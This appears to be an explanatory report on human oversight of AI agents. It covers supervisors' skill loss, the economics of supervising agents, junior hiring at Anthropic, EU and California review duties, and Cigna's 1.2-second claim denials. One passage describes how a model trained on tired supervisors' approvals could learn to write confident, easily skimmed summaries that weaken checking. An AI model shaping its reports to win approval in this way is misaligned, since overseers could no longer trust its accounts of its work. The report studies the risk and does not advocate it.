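People who use AI can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software developers complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, those given the assistant for the tasks averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which reviewers have to do. Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than those who mainly had it write the code, though keener learners may have been more likely to ask. The quiz covered a single session, so it is unclear whether those who scored lower would have caught up after a few weeks of work.

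For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that using Claude may weaken the coding skills they need to use it well, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One reason is that programmers who trace a fault themselves also read code unrelated to it, which teaches them how the system works. Claude often takes them straight to the fault, so they miss that learning. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

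The engineers disagreed about how much this matters. One admitted to losing skills but expected to be able to recover them if necessary, and another sometimes solved problems without Claude to stay sharp. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, and the answers were not anonymous, so staff may have been reluctant to criticise the company's product. Most were also still closely involved in the work, with more than half saying they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. Engineers who supervise today's more capable agents may get less practice.

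### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and blame much of the problem on how developers design agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and the information they need is scattered through long records. Users start approving steps by habit and lose track of what the agent is doing, while their own skills weaken from lack of use.

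Training could make this worse, because developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, a model trained on their approvals may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would encourage even less careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this loop but give no evidence that it has already happened with agents.

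Proposed remedies include having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related changes for review and automating checks that need no judgement. An agent could also prompt people to state which assumption their approval depends on. Employers could enforce breaks, divide long-running tasks between shifts, drop targets that reward volume and make sure that nobody gives an approval they benefit from.

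Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see whether supervisors catch them. This works even when supervisors don't notice their attention slipping, as it tends to during a long session. But it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and the researchers warn that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. Supervisors who fear for their jobs might then reject anything slightly unusual.

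Regular practice without AI addresses skill loss most directly, but it takes a lot of time. Suppose an accountant needs an hour to prepare a tax return by hand and ten minutes to review one that an agent has prepared. Reviewing 40 returns takes 400 minutes. Preparing two of them by hand instead raises the total to 500 minutes, so practising on one return in 20 adds 25% to the working time. A firm under pressure to cut costs would probably drop the practice first, since any harm might not show for years.

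One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to supervise agents well. They argue more convincingly against relying on better explanations and records, because explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and no interface can make up for a supervisor who is exhausted or does not know the subject.

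The paper reviews earlier research and does not test its remedies together. Much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, short experiments and people's own accounts. It also cites early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so developers who add these safeguards might lose customers to those who don't.

### What supervisors learn

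Supervising AI may also build skills. Several engineers told Anthropic that Claude let them work in areas they used to avoid, and some said they learned faster because they could test more ideas. They also compared the change to earlier ones in programming. For example, few programmers now manage a computer's memory by hand, because modern languages do it for them, and most do not miss the skill.

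The comparison works only if agents become as dependable as those languages. Programmers can forget how memory works because they rarely have to check that the language has handled it correctly, but they still have to check agents' code. Working in more areas can also make checking harder. One engineer who normally works on the parts of a program that users never see built a complex interface with Claude, and said the result was far better than they could have made. Someone in that position can learn a lot from the agent, but may not recognise a subtle fault in its work.

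Some evidence suggests that people can learn from AI and keep what they learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. The doctors were also learning to do a task with AI's help, rather than to supervise a system that does the task alone.

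Neither side has measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes after a year or two of supervising it, which is the skill in dispute. An employer could find out by testing new supervisors on work with known errors, testing them again on similar work a year later, and comparing their progress with that of colleagues who still did the work by hand. Even a good result would apply mainly to people who had learned the job before agents took it over. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned to program "the hard way", and that they would worry more about their skills if they were just starting out.

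## How do jobs change when people supervise AI labour?

When agents take over routine work, people spend more of their time choosing tasks, judging results and handling what the agents cannot. The number of these jobs and how well they pay depend largely on how often agents need help and whether the agents can detect when they need it. Employers seem to prefer experienced people for these jobs, which could leave beginners with fewer ways to gain experience.

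### Passing problems upwards

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model of a firm in which workers attempt every problem and pass up the ones they cannot solve. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a later version in which a "solver" handles these exceptions. In a call centre, for example, most staff answer ordinary questions and a specialist hears only about the unusual ones. The number of workers that one solver can support is:

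workers per solver = 1 ÷ (time per request × share of problems the workers cannot solve)

Suppose AI agents solve 90% of their problems and refer the rest to a supervisor, who spends a tenth as long on each referral as an agent spends on one problem. While 100 agents work on one problem each, the supervisor has just enough time to handle the ten they refer, so one person covers 100 problems. If the supervisor has to check every output, and each check takes as long as a referral, one person covers only ten.

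| Problems the agents solve | Covered if agents pass up only their failures | Covered if the supervisor checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 |

Better agents let a supervisor who handles only exceptions oversee much more work, but they don't help one who has to check everything. Fan-out, the number of agents a person can keep busy at once, also falls when every result needs a long review.

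The figure of 100 depends on agents detecting their own failures. In the model, a worker who cannot solve a problem produces nothing, so the failure is obvious, but an AI agent may produce a plausible wrong answer. If 100 agents fail ten times but detect only five of the failures, the supervisor receives five requests for help and the other five mistakes go out uncorrected. This leaves the supervisor free for half the period, so an employer who looked only at workload might assign another 100 agents. The supervisor would then look more productive, but ten mistakes would go out.

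Quick checks are a compromise. If checking an output takes 0.02 periods, fixing a failure takes 0.1, and one output in ten fails, each problem takes an average of 0.03 periods and one person can cover about 33. This works only if the check finds the failures.

### Who gains and who loses?

Ide and Talamàs extend the model to an economy where firms can turn computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. They assume computing power is abundant enough that human time is the main constraint. The effects depend on how much the agents know and whether they are autonomous, meaning they can do the work themselves as well as give advice.

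If autonomous agents know about as much as ordinary workers, they make routine work cheaper and increase demand for people who can handle exceptions. The most knowledgeable workers move up into that role. The best existing experts switch to supervising agents, so the people still in routine jobs rely on less knowledgeable helpers and become less productive.

If the agents know as much as the people who used to handle exceptions, the opposite happens. The least knowledgeable experts return to routine work because workers can get cheap advice from an agent. Someone who was promoted for knowing slightly more than their colleagues could lose that advantage.

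In both cases, people whose knowledge matches the agents' earn less than before, and the most knowledgeable people earn more. The least knowledgeable people gain only if the agents are good enough. Total income from work rises.

The least knowledgeable people do best when AI can only give advice, because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their routine work. The most knowledgeable prefer autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a government that restricted AI's autonomy would reduce both inequality and output.

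The model also gives a formula for what a person who supervises agents earns:

supervisor's pay = number of agents × (share of problems the supervisor can solve − share the agents can solve)

A supervisor earns only the value of the problems they solve that the agents could not. If 100 agents each attempt one problem per period and solve 90% of them, a supervisor who can solve 95% earns the value of five solved problems per period, and one who can solve everything earns the value of ten. If the agents improve to 94%, they leave fewer problems unsolved, so each supervisor can cover about 167 agents. The supervisor who can solve 95% then earns the value of only about 1.7 solved problems, while the one who can solve everything still earns the value of ten.

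These results assume that knowledge can be measured on a single scale, so a person who knows more than an agent can solve everything the agent can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) considers people and machines with different strengths. When the machine tries first, a person's value depends on how likely they are to succeed where it failed. An experienced negotiator who cannot write a contract might therefore be worth more to a law firm than someone who drafts contracts well but struggles with the same clauses as the agent.

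Ide and Talamàs also treat each person's knowledge as fixed, so their model can show who would supervise agents today but not how anyone would learn to do it.

### What changed at Anthropic

The share of Anthropic employees' interactive AI sessions spent on "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's report on the October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues. These are shares of AI sessions, so they do not measure how many hours people spend supervising.

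Some boundaries between jobs also became less clear. Engineers described themselves as managers of agents, according to TechRadar, while managers doubled the number of code changes they made. Despite the use of agents, the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and Diario TI reports a 16% increase even among technical staff who managed nobody.

Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. Their share of all technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025. The company tripled in size within a year and hired more technical staff overall, so these percentages do not show how the number of junior hires changed. For example, a company that hired 27 juniors among 100 people one year and 27 among 300 the next would show the same drop in the junior share of hires.

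Hiring managers also began to put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge and execution. In 2024 they mentioned candidates' experience with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical jobs and 7% for other jobs. NDTV reports that by 2026 the rate had tripled for technical jobs and quadrupled for other jobs, which puts them at about 15% and 28%. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar reason for hiring more experienced people: "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

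There is some evidence that AI contributed to the decline in junior hiring. Junior vacancies fell particularly sharply after December 2025, and by April engineering and research teams were giving less priority to lower-level hiring. In a company survey that month, roughly one in three machine learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. But most managers did not say this, and people do not always know why they made a decision.

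One company's records cannot show how much of the change AI caused, because nobody can observe the same company growing without AI. Anthropic was expanding quickly and becoming better known, which may have attracted more experienced applicants. It may also have wanted people who could start work with little training. Researchers compared the output of engineers who adopted coding agents with that of engineers who didn't, but the comparison didn't cover hiring. It is also limited because employees chose whether to adopt the tools, as Exame's *Adeus, código júnior?* (2026) notes. An AI company also has unusually easy access to agents and to staff keen to use them, so even a firm causal finding might not apply to a bank or a hospital.

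A stronger study would compare many similar companies that adopted agents at different times and check whether junior hiring fell after each adoption. Comparing companies that chose to adopt agents with those that didn't would be weaker. In a working paper mentioned by Diario TI, Kim and Koning found that start-ups built around AI had about 25% fewer employees than comparable ones. They could not show that AI caused the difference, and noted that total employment could still rise if AI helped people start more companies.

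### Who supervises agents well?

People who understand the subject tend to succeed more often with coding agents, even if they are not programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. They therefore had to check most execution decisions afterwards or trust them.

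A typical session had about four turns, and the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words in each. Reading those roughly 9,600 words would take about 40 minutes at Brysbaert's rate of 238 words a minute.

Anthropic used its AI model to rate each person's expertise in the task at hand, based on how precisely they gave instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could count as an expert if they knew which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts had to follow and noticed when the script broke one.

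| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per instruction | About 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | About 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |

"Verified success" means that the model judged the person to have achieved their aim, based on firm evidence such as passing tests. Across all sessions with a clear goal, novices reached it 15% of the time, and everyone rated intermediate or higher reached it 28% to 33% of the time. Most of the benefit came from working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

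Professional background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they were used to delegating. They may also have been more likely to tell the agent it had done what they wanted, which counted as evidence of success.

The analysis compared sessions whose work was similar in kind and value, but it cannot show that expertise caused success. The model inferred both expertise and success from the same conversation, so a person whose session went smoothly might have looked more expert than they were. Anthropic also did not know whether anyone used the code afterwards. A session could count as successful even if its code had a fault that neither the person nor the tests had found. So the results are better evidence about directing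 agents than about reviewing their work, where deep expertise may matter more.

### Where would future reviewers come from?

If agents do the work that today's experts learned from, companies may eventually run short of people who can review the agents' work. Suppose a firm has 100 senior reviewers, four retire each year, and a junior needs five years to replace one. If the firm stops hiring juniors now, those already in training can fill the vacancies for five years, so nothing seems wrong. After ten years, it has 80 senior reviewers. It could recruit from other firms, unless they have all stopped training juniors too.

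*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI differs from earlier automation because it often replaces the entry-level work through which people become experts. Cash machines and office software replaced particular tasks but often left other ways to enter the occupation. The paper does not measure a shortage of experienced staff.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains why employers might stop training people even if experience remains valuable. In its model, novices accept lower wages in return for learning beside an expert. Suppose a junior does $50,000 of useful work a year and takes up $20,000 of a senior colleague's time. The firm can pay the junior up to $30,000 without losing money. If an AI agent can do the same work for $10,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the firm, and the junior would have to pay the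 firm $10,000 for it to break even. Few beginners could afford that, and the firm has little reason to cover the cost if a competitor can hire the junior after training.

Payroll data provide the best evidence that young people are already losing opportunities. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed a sample of 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

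The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not from people leaving their jobs, and it appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment was steady or rising where people use AI to support their work. One would expect both patterns if agents were replacing beginners' work.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education levels of different occupations, and some of the trends began before generative AI. It is also larger in their data than in national surveys.

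Other evidence is mixed. Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points from three years earlier, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's researchers had found a barely statistically significant decline in young people's hiring, and that hiring of software engineers had recently increased. Companies could still be hiring fewer beginners if they are hiring more experienced engineers instead.

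Accounts from other professions also conflict. Ide and Talamàs cite research by Beane and Anthony, who found that junior analysts at investment banks had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that had brought them together. But they also cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said AI let juniors spend less time reviewing documents and more on clients and legal analysis. Juniors may learn faster if they do harder work with an expert nearby, but may learn less if nobody has time to explain why the agent's answer is wrong.

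The coding sessions are somewhat reassuring, because a beginner may need only a working knowledge of a subject to direct an agent well. But they do not show whether a beginner can acquire that knowledge by directing agents. This problem differs from experienced people losing skills, because someone who has never learned a job has no earlier skill to recover.

Anthropic has responded by setting up a system to identify jobs at risk early and by moving employees into other roles. Employees with at least a year's tenure were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. These measures help people who already have jobs, but Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes the report as saying, "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with". Wilmers and colleagues call for government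 retraining and income support, but these would not replace years of practice beside an expert.

A company that wants to train future reviewers could set aside some work for juniors to do themselves. The juniors would then compare their answers with an agent's and explain the differences to a senior colleague. The company would have to treat the extra time as a training cost, because the agent could have done the work more cheaply. Several companies might share that cost through a joint training scheme, so that none would lose its whole investment when a trainee moved to a competitor.

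### A lasting job or a temporary one?

Some people expect supervision to become a lasting, well-paid occupation. Anthropic economist Peter McCrory argues that AI struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction and oversight more valuable (Axios, *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's time and make them about ten times as productive (Fortune, July 2026).

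This forecast assumes that people remain better than AI at the tasks they keep, and that customers want much more of the product. If each accountant can handle ten times as many tax returns but clients need only twice as many, the firm needs a fifth as many accountants. High pay also requires skills that are hard to find. If most people could learn to check an agent's work in a day, the job would probably pay little, even if it prevented many errors.

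Others expect human supervision to shrink as AI gets better at the work and at checking it. An Anthropic policy document warns that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor", and in June Amodei said that the technology might inherently cause lasting job losses. For supervisors to be replaced too, AI would have to recognise its own failures, resolve the exceptions and decide what people want well enough that human involvement adds little.

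Better checking alone would not necessarily eliminate the supervisor's job, but it could reduce the number of supervisors needed. Suppose supervisors check every output and each covers ten problems, so 1,000 problems require 100 supervisors. If an AI checker reliably sends them only the 10% of outputs that are wrong, ten supervisors are enough. Employment would return to 100 only if the amount of work grew tenfold. The remaining supervisors' work would also change, since nearly everything they saw would be a difficult exception.

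If AI could resolve those exceptions too, even experts would lose their advantage. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people are worse off when AI can solve every problem they can. If there is also more computing power than useful work for it, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed.

Routine checking therefore looks more likely to be a temporary part of the job than deciding what an agent should do. People still made most of the planning decisions in the coding sessions, and some of those decisions depend on preferences that an agent cannot know without asking. But the sessions ended in April 2026, and people may delegate more planning as agents improve. An employer could track this by giving a second AI system the problems that agents refer to a supervisor and recording how many only the supervisor can solve. If that number approached zero, the supervisor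 would no longer be adding much, even if the agents still made mistakes.

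## Does a legal duty of human review make the review real?

A legal duty of human review can ensure that a person signs off each decision, but not that they examine it properly first. The European Union's AI Act requires reviewers to be competent and able to overrule the AI system. It sets no general limit on how many cases they handle and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. People can still enforce such duties. In 2025 a US judge rejected a health insurer's argument that a doctor who only pushed the button on a decision had still made it.

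### The European rules

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. As National Law Review explains, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies that sell such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to:

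- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of this applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

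A reviewer could have every ability on the list and still have too much to review. Suppose a trained recruiter has full authority to overrule the software but receives 2,000 recommended rejections in a 40-hour week, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A lawyer could argue that nobody can oversee effectively at that speed, but the Act contains no number that would settle the argument, and Article 26 lets organisations organise their own resources. The only number in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, but the Article sets no minimum time for each check.

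The seller could still set a limit, because it has to identify oversight measures for customers to carry out. For example, a recruitment software company could specify that one person should review no more than 60 rejections a day. But it has little commercial reason to do so, since a low limit would make its product more expensive to use. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias may not help much either, because training and instructions did not prevent the bias in experiments.

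Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, as the refusal of a loan would. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but that person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so the article's reach depends largely on what counts as human involvement.

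Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. To be more than a "token gesture", oversight must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. This test depends on what the reviewer actually does, whereas Article 14 is mainly about what the system allows them to do. The test is still hard to apply. If a bank's loan officers approve 1,000 of the software's recommendations in a row, either the software was right or the officers had stopped checking, and the guidelines set no minimum review time or detection rate that would help an inspector decide which.

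Most work agents do falls outside both laws. A faulty program or badly drafted sales contract may cost a company a great deal, but it is usually not a decision about a person or the output of a high-risk system.

### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer cannot use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading.

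In August, Allwork.Space described a draft that would have required the reviewer to "independently investigate and corroborate" the decision. The final wording, as National Law Review quotes it, requires the employer to "direct a human to corroborate" it, and the data that the system used can be enough for that. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for slow packing because a faulty scanner missed half of their parcels. A reviewer who checks only the scanner data will find that it supports the recommendation.

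The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might avoid the duty by claiming that the software was one factor among several. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. It doesn't cover hiring or promotion, but a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

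The table compares the limits and standards that each law sets for review. The entries for California follow National Law Review's summary.

| | Limit on cases | Minimum time per case | Staffing | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | None | Competent, trained people with authority and support; two people for remote biometric identification | None |
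| GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines | None | None | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | None |
| No Robo Bosses Act | None listed | None listed | A person to corroborate the decision | None listed |

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, long enough to read about five words. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would have taken about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 80 doctors full time for the two months.

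Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of those that made the test or treatment necessary. If it was not, the software flagged the claim, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee told ProPublica. Each month, doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

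Cigna had previously paid many small claims without review, because having a nurse and a doctor examine a claim before denying it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 its staff estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, probably less than a proper review would have cost, so the saving depended on the doctors doing very little.

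One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals. That rate may overstate how often the denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

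Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and published a fuller reply in July 2023, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology that used no algorithms or AI and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, that patients had already received their treatment, and that doctors could resubmit failed claims with a different diagnosis code. It also said that its medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match, but did not say how long they spent.

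The software's simplicity partly supports Cigna. A doctor who has checked a list of matching codes knows what the software will do with it, and may not need to examine every mismatch at length. But the list could not reflect anything the codes left out, which was the reason for having a doctor decide. AI agents are harder to approve in bulk because no list shows in advance what they will do.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and California law allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions because they used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion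 to Dismiss*. The judge found that a process in which an algorithm decides and a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the plan. He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide how the doctors had worked. He also dismissed the claims about PxDx from three of the six patients, because the evidence showed that Cigna had not used it on their bills. Cigna (2025) has since denied the allegation about review times and disputes that PxDx is an algorithm. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. A similar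 case is under way in Connecticut.

The ruling suggests that a duty of review can have force even if it sets no minimum time, at least in an extreme case. A judge might find it much harder to say whether a 60-second review was enough. The patients could cite a figure only because Cigna kept records of its doctors' speed and reporters obtained them.

### Who takes the blame?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that oversight rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they require people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do, such as reliably recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who has the final say. If a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor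 can blame that person.

A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then be able to review and approve the agency's case.

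Whether an oversight rule helps or harms depends on what would happen without it. If a welfare office would have abandoned a flawed system but keeps it because a caseworker signs each decision, the rule has made things worse. If the office would have used the system anyway, even a caseworker who catches one error in ten is an improvement. Green's survey shows the policies' assumptions about people, but it can't show which case is more common.

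*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of a machine they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light in the control room had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

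Cigna's medical directors were in a similar position. They signed the letters, and ProPublica named several of them, but other people had designed the list and the scorecards. The directors had more choice than operators in an emergency, since a doctor could have objected to signing 60,000 denials in a month. The lawsuit is against the company. The AI Act and the California law also place their duties on organisations, so a reviewer is more likely to be blamed by an employer or the press than penalised under either law.

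### Why a named person still helps

A human reviewer can be useful even if they catch few errors. Someone who has lost a job or a benefit needs a person who can hear their side and has the power to change the decision. Under the California law, an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to dismiss a worker must tell them so and say whom they can contact. The worker can also ask for a description of the data used. In the warehouse example, the worker could then point out that the scanner was broken, which no reviewer would have learned from the data alone.

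The requirement that a doctor decide also gave Cigna's patients grounds to sue. If their plans and California law had allowed software to deny claims, the 1.2-second reviews would have been embarrassing but probably would not have violated the plans or the law.

These benefits don't require the same person to check every case and take responsibility for the results. A company could name as responsible the executive who decides how many reviewers to hire, since that person can change the workload. It could also give appeals to someone who took no part in the original decision and has time to investigate. If few people appeal, this will still miss most errors, so the company would also need to check decisions that nobody contests.

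### A duty that inspectors could test

A duty of review would be easier to enforce if it specified something an inspector could measure. The simplest measure is a caseload limit. A limit of 40 adverse decisions a day would give each reviewer 12 minutes per decision in an eight-hour day. The limit could apply only to decisions against someone, as California's rule on medical denials does. An insurer could then approve small claims automatically, as Cigna used to, instead of hiring more reviewers.

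Medicine has a precedent for limiting a reviewer's workload. US federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes a slide. The laboratory must also have someone re-examine at least 10% of the slides that the first person judged normal. A regulator would need a different limit for each kind of work, because five minutes may be too long for a simple invoice and far too short for a dismissal.

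Planted errors can show whether reviewers use their time well, which a caseload limit can't. An organisation could mix 200 cases with known errors into the normal queue and make sure none took effect. If reviewers caught 120, their detection rate would be 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. The planted cases would have to be rare, because people find more errors when errors are common. If one case in a hundred were planted, the test would need 20,000 cases. A large insurer could manage that, but a firm that dismisses 30 people a year could not, so small firms might have to share a test.

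Organisations could also publish how often reviewers override the machine, but this rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 300. If 250 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, reviewers caught half of the errors and reversed 50 correct recommendations. If only 50 were wrong, they caught a tenth of the errors and reversed 250 correct recommendations. The override rate is 3% either way, so regulators would need the detection rate as well. They should also avoid setting a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

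No regulator appears to require this full set of measures for people who oversee AI, but some of the data may become available anyway. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, organisations will have to keep their systems' logs for at least six months. If those logs record when a reviewer opened and closed each case, an inspector could calculate the average review time without relying on a leak.
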